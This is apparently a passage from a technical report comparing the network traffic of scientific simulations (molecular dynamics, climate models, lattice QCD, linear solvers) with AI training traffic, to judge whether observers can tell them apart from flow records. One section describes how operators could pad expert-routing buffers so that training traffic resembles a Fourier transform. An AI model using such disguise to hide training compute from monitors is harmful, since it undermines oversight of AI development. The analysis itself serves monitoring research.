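The training run also sends gradients and weights, which bring its total rate on the wider network to 4.4 gigabytes per second. Between a fifth and somewhat more than a third of the simulation's 1.6 gigabytes per second of halo traffic stays inside the server, depending on how the server's four accelerators share the space. The simulation therefore sends 1.0 to 1.3 gigabytes per second over the wider network, and training sends three to four times as much.

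A gap of that size is a poor way to tell the jobs apart, because training runs differ from one another by more. The low-communication version of the Llama 3 run, with each copy as its own group, would send 1.4 gigabytes per second, while the upper estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was 15 gigabytes per second.

Packet counts don't help distinguish the two jobs either. Even a 53-kilobyte message fills about 13 packets of 4 kilobytes, so the average packet is nearly full in both.

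### Element edges in E3SM

E3SM's atmosphere model covers the globe with small patches called elements, each with a horizontal grid of 4 × 4 points. Adjacent elements share the points along their common edge. The model computes each element's contribution to the values at those points, then adds up the contributions from all the elements that meet there. When the elements belong to different ranks, the ranks swap their contributions. The exchange carries only data for the shared edge points, so the halo has no depth.

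*A GPU-accelerated simulation of rapid intensification of a tropical cyclone* (2025) describes the same kind of summation in NUMA, another atmosphere model built from elements. Each element belongs to exactly one rank, and all the elements in a column are on the same rank.

E3SM advances the winds and temperatures in stages within each time step. Each stage needs consistent values at the edges, and the model exchanges edge values again when it smooths the fields and transports moisture. Each process can keep the same exchange partners throughout the run because the grid stays fixed. *Performance and scaling of the LFRic weather and climate model* (2024) describes how LFRic, another climate model, uses a library to work out routing tables for its halo exchanges.

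If a global grid of 6 × 1,024 × 1,024 elements, with points about 3 kilometres apart, were split across 6,144 accelerators, each would hold a patch of 32 × 32 elements with 97 points along each side. With 128 vertical levels, five fields and 8 bytes per number, an accelerator would send 97 × 128 × 5 × 8 bytes, or about 500 kilobytes, to each neighbour that shares an edge. It would send about 5 kilobytes to a neighbour that touches only at a corner. With one element per rank, the message for a whole edge would be about 20 kilobytes.

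If the model takes steps of 10 simulated seconds with ten exchanges each and runs 100 times faster than real time, each step lasts 100 milliseconds and each accelerator sends 0.2 gigabytes per second. All these inputs are assumptions. Other versions of E3SM run much faster on coarser grids. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) reports a target of 1,000 to 2,000 times real time for one of them and shows that such speeds need strong scaling, which leaves each accelerator little work per step and makes the run very sensitive to fixed delays.

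The ocean and sea ice add exchanges at much shorter intervals. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026), which describes a different ocean model from the one in E3SM, breaks down the time taken by one step on four accelerators. The sea ice takes about 14 milliseconds, almost all of it spent on 120 sub-steps that each need a halo exchange, or one exchange roughly every 0.12 milliseconds. Communication and duplicated work in the halos account for about a third of the whole step.

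### Four dimensions in lattice simulations

In four dimensions, a block of L⁴ points has eight faces of L³ points each, so the ratio of surface to volume is 8/L. For a block of 32⁴ points, about a million, the ratio is 25%. A three-dimensional cube with as many points would be 102 points wide and have a ratio of 6%. Lattice simulations therefore exchange a lot of data relative to their computation.

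*Parallelizing the QUDA Library for Multi-GPU Calculations in Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics* (Babich, Clark and Joó, 2010) describes a solver that stores the quark field as 24 numbers per point. The solver's formula uses only half of this information for a neighbour in any one direction, so a program can compress the 24 numbers to 12 before sending them. A face of 32³ = 32,768 points then takes 32,768 × 12 × 4 bytes, or 1.6 megabytes, in single precision. Many solvers colour the points like a chessboard and process one colour at a time, which halves the size of each message to 0.8 megabytes and doubles the number of messages.

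The speed of the accelerator's memory largely determines how often these messages recur. The counts that Babich and colleagues list add up to 456 numbers loaded or stored per point, or 1,824 bytes. *Scaling SU(2) to 1000 GPUs using HiRep* (2024) reports that a similar code reaches 82% of peak memory bandwidth on a single AMD processor. An H100 that reached the same percentage of its 3.35 terabytes per second would take about 0.7 milliseconds for one pass over the block. If all eight faces border on other ranks, the accelerator sends 12.6 megabytes in that time, or 18 gigabytes per second. With eight blocks per server in a 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 arrangement, five of each block's eight faces lead out of the server, so each accelerator sends about 11 gigabytes per second over the wider network. The true mean is lower because the solver does other work between passes, including the global sums.

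A lattice simulation may well send more than the Llama 3 training run did. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (2026) reports that memory bandwidth and communication often limit these codes more than arithmetic does. In the HiRep tests, weak scaling was nearly perfect up to 1,000 accelerators, but strong scaling lost efficiency beyond 128, probably because the lattice was divided so finely that the computation inside each block was too short to hide the halo exchange.

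### The five features side by side

The table collects the estimates. The rates for the simulations include traffic inside the server, whereas all the pipeline traffic crosses the wider network.

| Feature | GROMACS | E3SM atmosphere | Lattice simulation | Llama 3 pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 6 | About 8 | Up to 8 | 2 |
| Message size | 53–80 kB | 500 kB at edges, 5 kB at corners | 0.8–1.6 MB | 34 MB |
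| Period | 0.24 ms | 100 ms, with an exchange about every 10 ms | 0.7 ms | 6.2 s, with a message about every 24 ms |
| Mean rate | 1.6 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 18 GB/s | 1.4 GB/s |
| Regularity | Sizes change slightly every few hundred steps | Fixed sizes and partners | Fixed sizes and partners | Fixed sizes and partners |

Message size distinguishes these four cases well, but other cases are closer in size. A pipeline for a small model with a width of 768, processing one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time with 2 bytes per number, sends messages of 1,572,864 bytes, exactly the size of a face of the lattice block above. The gap is wider for large models. A lattice block with 34-megabyte faces would be 89 points wide and need an estimated 84 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an H100 has. But Meta's library spread the data for each partner over 16 flows, so a flow record might show pieces of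 about 2 megabytes, close to the size of a lattice face.

**The number of partners** is a weaker clue than the table suggests, because each accelerator in the Llama 3 run has two ring neighbours for gradients and weights as well as its two pipeline neighbours. Together, these links form a 16 by 128 grid of accelerators that wraps around in both directions. A simulation that divides its space along two directions, as the HiRep tests did, produces the same kind of grid, also with four partners each.

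The position of an accelerator within its server may be a better clue. In the Llama 3 layout, each accelerator communicates over the wider network only with accelerators in the same position in other servers. In a simulation with a 2 × 2 × 2 block in each server, an accelerator on the right side of one block exchanges data with one on the left side of the next. However, this clue depends on the layout the operator chooses, and expert parallelism can remove it from training.

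**The period** differs most clearly between GROMACS and training, by a factor of more than 20,000. E3SM is closer to training, with exchanges about 10 milliseconds apart compared with about 24 milliseconds for pipeline messages. However, the atmosphere model doesn't have training's longer cycle, which lasts several seconds and ends in a large exchange of gradients.

**Regularity** hardly distinguishes halo exchange from pipeline traffic. In the GROMACS tests, the program reassigned atoms to ranks only every 200 steps, so message sizes should stay constant for about 50 milliseconds and then change slightly. Some solvers vary their messages within each cycle, but the variation repeats from cycle to cycle. The multigrid method works on successively coarser grids, and NERSC's records show messages shrinking as the grids get coarser. Nansamba and colleagues found that in one such code, some ranks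 had over 100 partners on the coarse grids, although most of the data moved between close neighbours on the fine ones.

GROMACS and a pipeline also both send data in two directions. GROMACS sends coordinates out and gets the same amount of force data back, just as a pipeline sends activations forward and gradients of the same size back. In GROMACS the forces come back within a fraction of a millisecond, whereas a pipeline may process many other micro-batches before the gradients return.

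### Training runs that exchange halos

Some AI models learn to forecast the weather from maps of past weather. At high resolution, the activations for one global map can exceed the memory of a single accelerator, so developers divide the map among several, much as a climate model divides the globe.

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, present a weather model that cuts the global map into 180 × 360 patches and processes them in windows of 9 × 18. Every second layer shifts the windows by half their size so information can spread between them. When the map is split across several accelerators, each one sends a slice from its boundary to one neighbour and receives a slice from another. In the backward pass, the slices travel the other way. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis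 For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, use the same software and call the operation a halo exchange.

The largest model has 1.24 billion weights and a width of 1,792, and each map is split across four accelerators. If the accelerators are arranged 2 × 2 and each number takes 2 bytes, the slices are 4 × 180 × 1,792 × 2 bytes (2.6 megabytes) in one direction and 9 × 90 × 1,792 × 2 bytes (2.9 megabytes) in the other. Both are larger than a lattice face and smaller than a Llama 3 pipeline message.

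The run still has the main feature of training traffic, which is that all 64 accelerators combine their gradients in every step. Each accelerator sends nearly 10 gigabytes per step to do this, if each gradient value takes 4 bytes. The halo slices add up to only about 0.35 gigabytes per step, assuming that each shifted layer also shifts the windows back. Subramanian and colleagues advise keeping each map within the four accelerators that NVLink connects, which keeps the halos off the wider network.

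Other developers have adopted the method. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) splits each map into upper and lower halves across two accelerators. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes its division of the map as inspired by classical numerical methods and suitable for thousands of accelerators. The computation documented so far is modest. The 1.24-billion-weight model took 2.25 × 10²¹ operations to train, about 17,000 times fewer than Llama 3 405B.

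Logs of library calls can be misleading in these cases. Subramanian and colleagues send their slices by calling an all-to-all function, even though each accelerator has data for only one neighbour. Simulations can also use all-to-all calls for halo exchange. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* compares several ways of carrying the same halo, including two forms of all-to-all, and finds that the fastest depends on the size of the job.

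### Simulations that run neural networks

Some molecular simulations now compute the forces between atoms with a neural network trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. The accelerators then do much the same arithmetic as in other AI work, but each box of atoms still needs data from adjacent boxes.

*Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) reports simulations on up to 1,024 accelerators. The program sends the coordinates and types of the halo atoms before each evaluation of its neural network, DPA4C, and returns the forces on them afterwards. This is nearly the same exchange as in GROMACS. In the largest test, with 2 billion atoms, each accelerator kept 83–91% of the speed it reached alone. *Unlocking Multi-Component Bulk-Materials Molecular Dynamics with a Small-Footprint Machine Learning Interatomic Potential* (2026) describes another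 neural network, tested on up to 144 accelerators, for which LAMMPS handles all MPI communication.

Neural networks with several layers may need to exchange more data. If a layer combines information from neighbouring atoms, the next layer needs the results for halo atoms too, so the ranks exchange lists of learned numbers between layers. *Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics* (2026) describes a program that does this in both directions through LAMMPS's usual halo functions, although its benchmarks used single accelerators. If each atom had 128 numbers of 4 bytes, an assumed but plausible figure, the data per halo atom would grow from 12 bytes to 512, and the GROMACS messages estimated earlier would grow to 2 to 3 megabytes.

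These numbers are effectively activations. The program also runs the network backwards to compute the force on each atom, which is the rate at which the energy changes as the atom moves. A time step therefore has a forward and a backward pass, like a training step, but the weights stay fixed, so the ranks have no weight gradients to combine.

Not all of these simulations use halo exchange. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) describes a simulation that runs an all-gather in each block of its neural network, giving every rank the learned features of all atoms. The paper estimates that on 32 servers each rank receives 384 times as much data as it owns. A halo exchange would reduce this to about 1.4 times, but would require changes to a model that others had already released. The simulation's traffic would look more like that of sharded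 training, which uses all-gathers to collect weights, than that of a climate model.

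## Fourier transforms in molecular dynamics compared with expert routing

Halo exchange connects only ranks that hold adjacent regions, but computing the electrical forces in a molecular simulation also requires all-to-alls. The closest counterpart to these all-to-alls in AI training is the expert traffic of mixture-of-experts models.

### From charges to forces

The electrical force between two charges falls only with the square of the distance between them. The number of atoms at a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so distant atoms can together exert a substantial force. Computing every pair directly would take too long, because a simulation of 2.9 million atoms has about 4.2 trillion pairs to compute in every time step.

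Particle-mesh Ewald avoids this by splitting the electrical potential at distance r from a charge into two terms:

1/r = erfc(αr)/r + erf(αr)/r.

Here erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, erfc is 1 − erf, and the constant α sets the distance at which the erf term becomes larger than the erfc term. The erfc term shrinks so quickly with distance that the program can compute it directly, using only nearby pairs. The erf term remains significant across the whole simulation but varies smoothly, so a grid with points about 0.12 nanometres apart can represent it.

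On such a grid, the potential at each point is a sum over the charges at all points, weighted by a function that depends only on their relative position. A Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves and turns this huge sum into one multiplication per wave. An evaluation then has five stages:

1. **Spread.** The program distributes each atom's charge over the nearby grid points.
2. **Forward transform.** It converts the grid of charges into an amplitude for every wave.
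3. **Multiply.** It multiplies each amplitude by a fixed factor, proportional to exp(−k²/4α²)/k², where k measures how rapidly the wave oscillates in space.
4. **Inverse transform.** It converts the amplitudes back into a grid, which now holds the potential.
5. **Gather.** It works out the force on each atom from the grid points around it.

*Long-range interactions*, in the LAMMPS manual, describes the same five stages for LAMMPS's PPPM (particle-particle/particle-mesh) method. Spreading and gathering need only a few layers of grid points from adjacent ranks, which is a small halo exchange. The multiplication needs no messages, so most of the grid traffic comes from the transforms.

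### Slabs and pencils

A three-dimensional transform works along complete lines of the grid, first in the x direction, then in y, then in z.

With a slab division, each of P ranks holds a stack of complete planes. It can transform these in x and y by itself, but every z line runs through all the slabs. The ranks therefore redistribute the grid in an all-to-all, called a transpose. If the grid takes G bytes, a rank holds G/P, cuts this into P equal parts, keeps one and sends the rest. Each message is

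G/P².

With a pencil division, each rank holds a bundle of complete lines in one direction. The ranks form a square with √P rows and √P columns. They need two transposes per transform, one within the rows and one within the columns. A rank now divides its G/P bytes among only √P ranks, so each message is

G/P^1.5.

A grid of 256 × 256 × 256 points, with 8 bytes for each single-precision complex number, takes 134 megabytes. With points 0.12 nanometres apart, it covers a volume that would hold the 2.9 million atoms mentioned above at about the density of water.

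| Division | Ranks | Partners | Size of one message | Sent per rank and transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs | 8 | 7 | 2.1 MB | 14.7 MB |
| Slabs | 64 | 63 | 33 kB | 2.1 MB |
| Pencils (2 × 4) | 8 | 1 and 3 | 8.4 MB and 4.2 MB | 21 MB |
| Pencils (8 × 8) | 64 | 7 and 7 | 262 kB | 3.7 MB |

Eight ranks cannot form a square, so they have two message sizes, one above and one below the 5.9 megabytes that the formula gives. All these figures are upper estimates for PME, because charges are real numbers, which lets a program store only about half the complex values.

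Going from 8 slabs to 64 shrinks the messages by a factor of 64, and eventually they become too small to send efficiently. NVIDIA's *How to Scale Fast Fourier Transforms to Exascale* reports that the performance of fixed-size transforms on H100s began to level off beyond 512 accelerators for a grid with 1,024 points a side, and beyond 1,024 for one with 2,048. If those tests used slabs and 8 bytes per point, the messages at these limits were 33 and 66 kilobytes. Transposes with much smaller messages are therefore probably rare in efficient accelerator jobs.

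### Dedicated ranks in GROMACS

GROMACS can give the grid work to a subset of ranks, the PME ranks, while the others compute short-range forces and move the atoms. An all-to-all among P ranks takes P(P − 1) messages, so using a quarter of the ranks cuts the number of messages to about a sixteenth. The GROMACS manual's chapter *Parallelization* recommends three short-range ranks for each PME rank in rectangular boxes and usually two in more rounded ones. According to *Getting good performance from mdrun*, GROMACS separates the ranks automatically above 16 processes.

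Until 2023, an accelerated GROMACS simulation could use only one accelerator for PME. Páll and Gray, in *Co-design Efforts for Major Performance Improvements in GROMACS GPU-Accelerated Parallelisation*, report that this typically limited such simulations to 4 to 8 accelerators. Their traffic included no transposes, only halo exchange and transfers between the PME accelerator and the rest. GROMACS 2023 can divide the transform among several accelerators with cuFFTMp, an NVIDIA library that, like the redesigned halo exchange, is built on NVSHMEM. NVIDIA tested it with four accelerators per server, one for PME and three for short-range forces. A simulation of 12.4 million atoms scaled well up to 256 accelerators, the largest number tested, where it ran 11 times as fast as with a single PME accelerator.

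In each time step, the short-range ranks send atom coordinates to the PME ranks, which later return forces. Suppose the simulation of 2.9 million atoms runs on 32 accelerators, eight of them for PME. Each of the 24 short-range accelerators then handles about 121,000 atoms. With three 4-byte numbers per atom, it sends 1.4 megabytes of coordinates to its PME accelerator and receives the same amount of force data. If three short-range accelerators share a server with the PME accelerator that serves them, these transfers stay on the server's internal links. The transposes all cross the wider network, because each PME accelerator is in a different server.

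A different placement can reverse this. GROMACS interleaves the two kinds of rank by default, but an operator can number them in separate blocks. If the eight PME ranks then share one server, none of the transposes cross the wider network. Instead, 24 accelerators send a total of 35 megabytes to that server in every step and receive as much in return. Large training runs don't normally have this many-to-few pattern, at least not in every layer or micro-batch.

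With one PME accelerator per server, the two kinds of rank also send very different amounts of data. In the slab division, a PME accelerator sends up to 29 megabytes per step for one forward and one inverse transform. A short-range accelerator sends about 1.2 megabytes per step, estimated by the method used earlier for GROMACS halos. Assuming a step takes 1 millisecond, the PME accelerator averages up to 29 gigabytes per second, more than half the capacity of a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection.

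Many simulations will never send transposes over the network. Doijade and colleagues put common biomolecular simulations at tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms, which is small for a modern server. *GROMACS on AMD GPU-Based HPC Platforms* found that in 2024, on the AMD machines it covers, PME simulations of typical size (below a million atoms) could not practically run across more than one server because they lacked a suitable distributed transform. Researchers can still fill a large machine by running many simulations at once, one per server, as *Breaking Down the Parallel Performance of GROMACS, a High-Performance Molecular Dynamics Software* (2022) points out. Racks with 72 linked accelerators keep even more transposes off the network, since a transform on 64 of them can stay entirely on the internal links.

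### Redistribution in LAMMPS

In LAMMPS, every rank normally takes part in the grid work. Each starts with a brick of the grid that matches its region of space. The program converts the bricks to x pencils, then to y pencils and then to z pencils, and the inverse transform reverses the sequence. With 64 ranks, the ranks exchange data in groups of 4 (the cube root of 64) for the first conversion and in groups of 8 for the other two. For the 256-point grid, each rank sends three messages of 524 kilobytes and then two sets of seven messages of 262 kilobytes.

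LAMMPS also uses more transforms. Its *kspace_modify command* explains that the default setting needs four per time step, one forward and three inverse, because the program converts the three components of the electric field separately. These four transforms require 12 redistributions, in which each rank sends an estimated 21 megabytes per step. Another setting needs two transforms and would halve this volume, but it requires a somewhat finer grid for the same accuracy. GROMACS with 64 PME ranks in a pencil decomposition would send about 7 megabytes per rank. An observer therefore can't predict the volume of transform traffic from the number of atoms alone.

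Other settings affect what an observer sees in different ways:

- By default, LAMMPS redistributes the grid through point-to-point messages. It can use collectives instead, which changes the MPI log a good deal but should hardly change the amount of data that each pair of ranks exchanges.
- Since December 2025, an option has allowed a rank to exchange data with several partners at once. The messages keep their size but overlap in time.
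- LAMMPS can also give PPPM to a separate set of ranks, which produces many-to-few transfers like those in GROMACS.
- A newer method, ESP, shrinks the grid to about an eighth, according to LAMMPS. The 262-kilobyte messages would shrink to 33.

### One expert layer of DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to work out the corresponding traffic for a large training run. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 accelerators and spread each layer's 256 experts across 64 of them. These 64 filled eight servers, and each token went to at most four of those servers.

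*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how this limit saves traffic. An accelerator sends only one copy of a token to each server, even if several of the token's chosen experts are there. The copy goes to the accelerator in the same position in that server, and the internal links distribute it from there. Each accelerator therefore has seven partners for its expert traffic on the wider network, as many as a PME rank has in the eight-slab example.

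For its communication library, DeepSeek describes the pre-training setting as 4,096 tokens per batch, with a width of 7,168. If each token goes to four of the eight servers and all servers are equally popular, an accelerator sends half its tokens to each partner. In the dispatch, with 1 byte per number, that makes

2,048 × 7,168 × 1 byte = 14.7 megabytes

per partner, or 103 megabytes in all. The results return as 2-byte numbers, which doubles these figures to 29.4 and 206 megabytes. The backward pass repeats both exchanges, so each accelerator sends about 617 megabytes per layer and batch.

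At the earlier estimate of 1,540 tokens per second per accelerator through 58 expert layers, each accelerator takes part in about 87 all-to-alls per second and sends roughly 13 gigabytes per second. This is slightly below the earlier upper limit of 15 gigabytes per second because some tokens stay in their own server.

| Feature | GROMACS, 8 PME ranks in slabs | DeepSeek-V3 expert layers |
|---|---|---|
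| Accelerators taking part | 1 in 4 | All |
| Partners on the wider network | 7 | 7 |
| Message size | 2.1 MB | 14.7 MB out, 29.4 MB back |
| Time between all-to-alls | 0.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Mean rate of those taking part | Up to 29 GB/s | 13 GB/s |
| Variation in size | None | Depends on routing |

If the simulation stores only half the complex values, its rate falls to 15 gigabytes per second, which brings the two rates closer. The gap in message size may also narrow, because DeepSeek's program splits sending across 10 channels. If each channel appeared as a separate flow, the dispatch would consist of pieces of about 1.5 megabytes.

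The doubling in size between dispatch and return could help distinguish expert routing from a Fourier transform, which sends the same amount in both directions. However, the doubling depends on DeepSeek's choice of number formats. A program that uses 2 bytes per value both ways sends equal volumes, and Li and colleagues found that the return then mirrors the dispatch.

### Equal messages and uneven ones

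The sizes of transform messages depend on the grid and the number of ranks, not on where the atoms are. Once the program has fixed the grid, the same messages recur in every step. GROMACS may adjust the grid spacing during the first 100 to 1,000 steps to balance the load.

Expert traffic depends on the text, and it would vary somewhat even with a perfectly fair router. If each of 4,096 tokens has a 50% chance of going to a given server, an average of 2,048 go there, with a standard deviation of 32, or 1.6% of the average. Real routers spread tokens less evenly because related tokens tend to go to the same experts.

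In *MixNet*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured expert routing traffic while training Mixtral 8×7B, a model with eight experts per layer, on 128 H800s in a production data centre. The load on each expert varied considerably from one training step to the next. This variation decreased as training went on, but most of the traffic in an exchange still ran between a few pairs of accelerators. In a Fourier transform over equal slabs, by contrast, all pairs exchange the same amount of data.

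Expert load is uneven in finished models too. *TopoEP* (2026) recorded the routing in all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. In most layers, a few experts received several times the average load. Of the eight busiest experts, 16% changed from one micro-batch to the next when the model processed mathematics, and 20% when it processed code. DeepSeek-V3's traffic should be more even on the wider network, because each message combines the tokens for 32 experts.

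Balance may not improve steadily over a training run either. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) analysed 20 saved versions of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and estimated how strongly its router favoured even loads over its preferred experts. This tendency rose sharply early on, levelled off, and then fell from a peak of 36 on the paper's scale to 8.5 at the end. An observer may therefore not see a fixed traffic pattern even late in the run.

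### When the two look alike

Operators can make expert traffic as uniform as that of a Fourier transform. Some training programs limit how many tokens an expert accepts and drop the rest, although DeepSeek-V3 dropped none. If a program with such a limit also pads every buffer to full size with zeros, all messages have the same length however the router assigns tokens. For the fair router above, buffers 8% larger than the average message would fit messages up to five standard deviations above the average. Real routing would need larger buffers or drop more tokens, so disguising the traffic this way uses extra bandwidth or possibly lowers model quality.

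Expert traffic can be just as regular in performance tests, since developers often assign tokens to experts evenly or at random. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that such tests are no substitute for trained routing, which changes over time, especially early in training. For the same reason, they would be a poor source of data for teaching a classifier to recognise expert traffic.

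Coarse flow records also hide some of the difference. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, a one-second record combines about 22 independent routings in each direction, which would reduce the random variation from 1.6% to about 0.3%. A lasting preference for certain pairs would still be visible.

Fourier transforms can also send messages of unequal size. If 64 ranks divide a grid with 90 points a side into slabs, 26 of them get two planes and 38 get one, so the largest messages are four times the size of the smallest. Versions of GROMACS that run PME on CPUs also send atoms between PME ranks before spreading the charges, and these messages change size as the atoms move. Message sizes that repeat exactly are therefore a better sign of a transform than equal sizes, provided the observer can separate the transposes from the other traffic.

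Fourier transforms and expert routing can even send the same amount of data between ranks. When a grid with 1,024 points a side is divided into slabs over 64 ranks, each rank sends 2,097,152 bytes to each of the 63 others. Each rank would send the same amount to each of the others in a small mixture-of-experts model with a width of 2,048, eight chosen experts per token, and 4,096 tokens on each of 64 ranks at 2 bytes per number, if the program sends a separate copy for each expert and the routing is perfectly even. At 0.12 nanometres between points, the grid would cover about 186 million atoms, far more than most molecular simulations have, but the same transposes occur in other codes that use large Fourier transforms.

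## Global reductions compared with gradient all-reduce

Many simulations also have to add up a quantity over the whole simulated space. They do this with an all-reduce, the same operation that combines gradients in data-parallel training. In a simulation, each accelerator often contributes a single 8-byte number to the sum, about 1.6 billion times less data than the 12.7 gigabytes of gradients each accelerator contributes in the Llama 3 example.

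### Conjugate gradients

These small sums often come from solving large systems of linear equations, written Ax = b. The list x holds the unknowns, perhaps one per grid point, b is a list of known values, and A is a matrix in which each row usually links a point only to its neighbours. With hundreds of millions of unknowns, direct elimination takes too much memory and time, so programs start from a guess and improve it.

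If A is symmetric and positive definite, the solution is the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The method of conjugate gradients moves towards that point one direction at a time. It keeps the current guess x, the residual r = b − Ax, which measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equations, and a search direction p. Each iteration has five steps:

1. **Apply the matrix.** Compute q = Ap, which takes a halo exchange of the values of p.
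2. **Find the step length.** Compute α = (r·r)/(p·q).
3. **Move.** Add αp to x and subtract αq from r.
4. **Measure the new residual.** Compute r·r again, and stop if it is small enough.
5. **Choose the next direction.** Set p to r + βp, where β is the new r·r divided by the old one.

The dot product p·q multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. A rank can do this for its own entries, but the step length depends on the total over all ranks. Steps 2 and 4 therefore each need an all-reduce of one 8-byte number, and no rank can continue until it has the result. In *Scalable s-step Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient with Chebyshev Basis and Gauss-Seidel Gram Solve*, D'Ambra, Bernaschi and colleagues (2026) also count two all-reduces per iteration when the program adds a preconditioner, an approximate solution that reduces the number of iterations.

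Suppose 1,024 ranks each hold a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 points, with one 8-byte unknown per point. In each iteration, a rank sends six halo messages of 80 kilobytes. If the library performs the two all-reduces by pairwise swaps, as in the four-rank example at the start, each takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 rounds. The rank therefore also sends 20 messages of 8 bytes. The all-reduces account for 20 of the 26 messages but only 160 of about 480,000 bytes.

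### Latency and bandwidth

The time a message takes is roughly a fixed delay, the latency, plus its size divided by the bandwidth. At 50 gigabytes per second, 8 bytes take 0.16 nanoseconds, whereas the latency is at least about a microsecond. D'Ambra and colleagues therefore ignore the size and estimate the time for an all-reduce among P ranks as

latency × log₂ P.

Doubling the number of ranks adds one round of communication. For gradients, bandwidth matters far more than the number of rounds. Sending Llama 3's 18.8 gigabytes of gradients and weights would take at least 0.38 seconds at the full speed of the network card.

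In *Triple Overlap in Pipelined Krylov Methods on Multi-GPU Systems*, Ekmekçibaşı, Trotter and colleagues (2026) found that a 16-byte all-reduce on 64 accelerators took 45.4 microseconds. A point-to-point message of 256 to 512 kibibytes, at least 16,000 times as large, took about as long. If the all-reduce had six rounds, each round took about 7.6 microseconds.

The share of time lost this way grows with the number of accelerators used on a problem of fixed size. In one test with 4.1 million unknowns, communication rose from 14% of the running time on 4 H100s to 55% on 64. *Communication-reduced Conjugate Gradient Variants for GPU-accelerated Clusters* (2025) reports the same trend on up to 64 accelerators. With each increase, the local vector updates took less time and communication for the dot products took more.

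For most of the matrices that Ekmekçibaşı and colleagues tested on 64 H100s, 10,000 iterations took about 1.5 seconds, or 0.15 milliseconds per iteration. The table compares this solver with the Llama 3 run, assuming that each solver iteration performs one 16-byte all-reduce in six pairwise swaps.

| Feature | Solver on 64 accelerators | Llama 3 gradients and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data each rank contributes | 16 bytes | 12.7 GB of gradients |
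| Time between reductions | 0.15 ms | 6.2 s |
| Mean rate sent per accelerator | 0.6 MB/s | 3 GB/s |
| Main limit on speed | Latency | Bandwidth |

The solver's arrays are 800 million times smaller than the gradient arrays, but it repeats its sums so often that its mean traffic rate is only about 5,000 times lower. That rate, 0.6 megabytes per second, would still be too small to distinguish from the halo traffic using byte counters, so an observer would need flow records to detect the sums.

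The time a small reduction takes can vary widely on a shared machine. In *Understanding Performance Variability on the Aries Dragonfly Network*, Groves, Gu and Wright (2017) timed all-reduces of 8 bytes to 8 kibibytes on a US supercomputer while other jobs were running. On 32 nodes, the times ranged from 100 to 1,400 microseconds. On 512 nodes, one all-reduce took 35 milliseconds, and array size explained only 0.1% of the variation in the slowest rank's time. Much of that variation appeared to come from competing traffic.

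### Hiding and combining the sums

Programmers have two main ways to reduce the waiting. Pipelined conjugate gradients rearranges the formulas so that one 16-byte all-reduce replaces two 8-byte ones, and the ranks can apply the matrix while it runs. Ekmekçibaşı and colleagues also ran the halo exchange alongside the all-reduce, which made the solver 18–47% faster on 64 accelerators than a version that overlapped only computation and halo exchange.

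D'Ambra and colleagues' s-step version groups s iterations together and needs only two all-reduces per group. Each all-reduce combines a small table of dot products instead of one number. With s = 10, the two tables hold an estimated 65 and 100 numbers, or 520 and 800 bytes, which is still tiny compared with gradients. The method requires extra arithmetic, so it saves time only on many ranks. In their model, it starts to save time at 646 ranks for s = 4 and 141,582 for s = 10, assuming weak scaling and a latency of 1 microsecond. A latency as high as the one estimated above would lower both thresholds considerably.

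### Oceans and atmospheres

Ocean models have to simulate fast waves in the height of the sea surface. These waves travel at about 200 metres per second, while most other motion in the ocean is slower than 2 metres per second. The models handle these waves separately as a two-dimensional problem, called the barotropic mode.

The Parallel Ocean Program (POP), the ocean component of the US Community Earth System Model, solves this problem implicitly, finding the surface height at all points together from a system of equations. *P-CSI v1.0, an accelerated barotropic solver for the high-resolution ocean model component* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2016) explains that this allows time steps of 172.8 seconds on a 0.1-degree grid, instead of 1.73 seconds. But the solver, a form of conjugate gradients that merges the two sums into one, still needed an all-reduce in every iteration. On about 4,000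 processor cores, these reductions took 68% of the barotropic time. On more than 16,000 cores, the barotropic mode took nearly half of the total run time.

Huang and colleagues replaced the solver with one that uses a Chebyshev-type iteration. It calculates its step lengths in advance from the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues, which limit how much the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. Rough estimates of these eigenvalues are enough, and the program makes them once at the start. The iterations then need no dot products and use an all-reduce only to check whether the residual is small enough. In the tests, the program checked this every ten iterations.

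Together with a better preconditioner, the new solver raised the speed on 16,875 cores from 6.2 to 10.5 simulated years per day. At 172.8 simulated seconds per time step, that shortens a step from about 76 to 45 milliseconds. *A Scalable Barotropic Solver for the Parallel Ocean Program*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, shows that the gain from the solver alone depends on the size of the job. The solver was 1.4 times faster for a coarse grid on up to 384 cores and 3.2 times faster for the fine grid on up to 9,128. The old version of POP made frequent small all-reduces, as one might expect of an ocean model, but the new one perhaps does not.

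MPAS-Ocean, the ocean component of E3SM, normally takes many short explicit sub-steps, which need halo exchanges but no global sums. E3SM (2019) announced an alternative implicit solver, based on conjugate gradients with one global sum per iteration. A later version used a different iterative method and a stronger preconditioner that cut the number of collectives by up to 90%. According to E3SM, this version solved the barotropic mode up to 2.9 times as fast as the sub-steps on 16,320 processors and made the whole model 1.9 times as fast. HPCwire's *Custom Software Speeds Up, Stabilizes High-Profile Ocean Model* reports that the implicit method still requires all processors to communicate at least 10 times per time step, and that its developers were moving it to GPUs.

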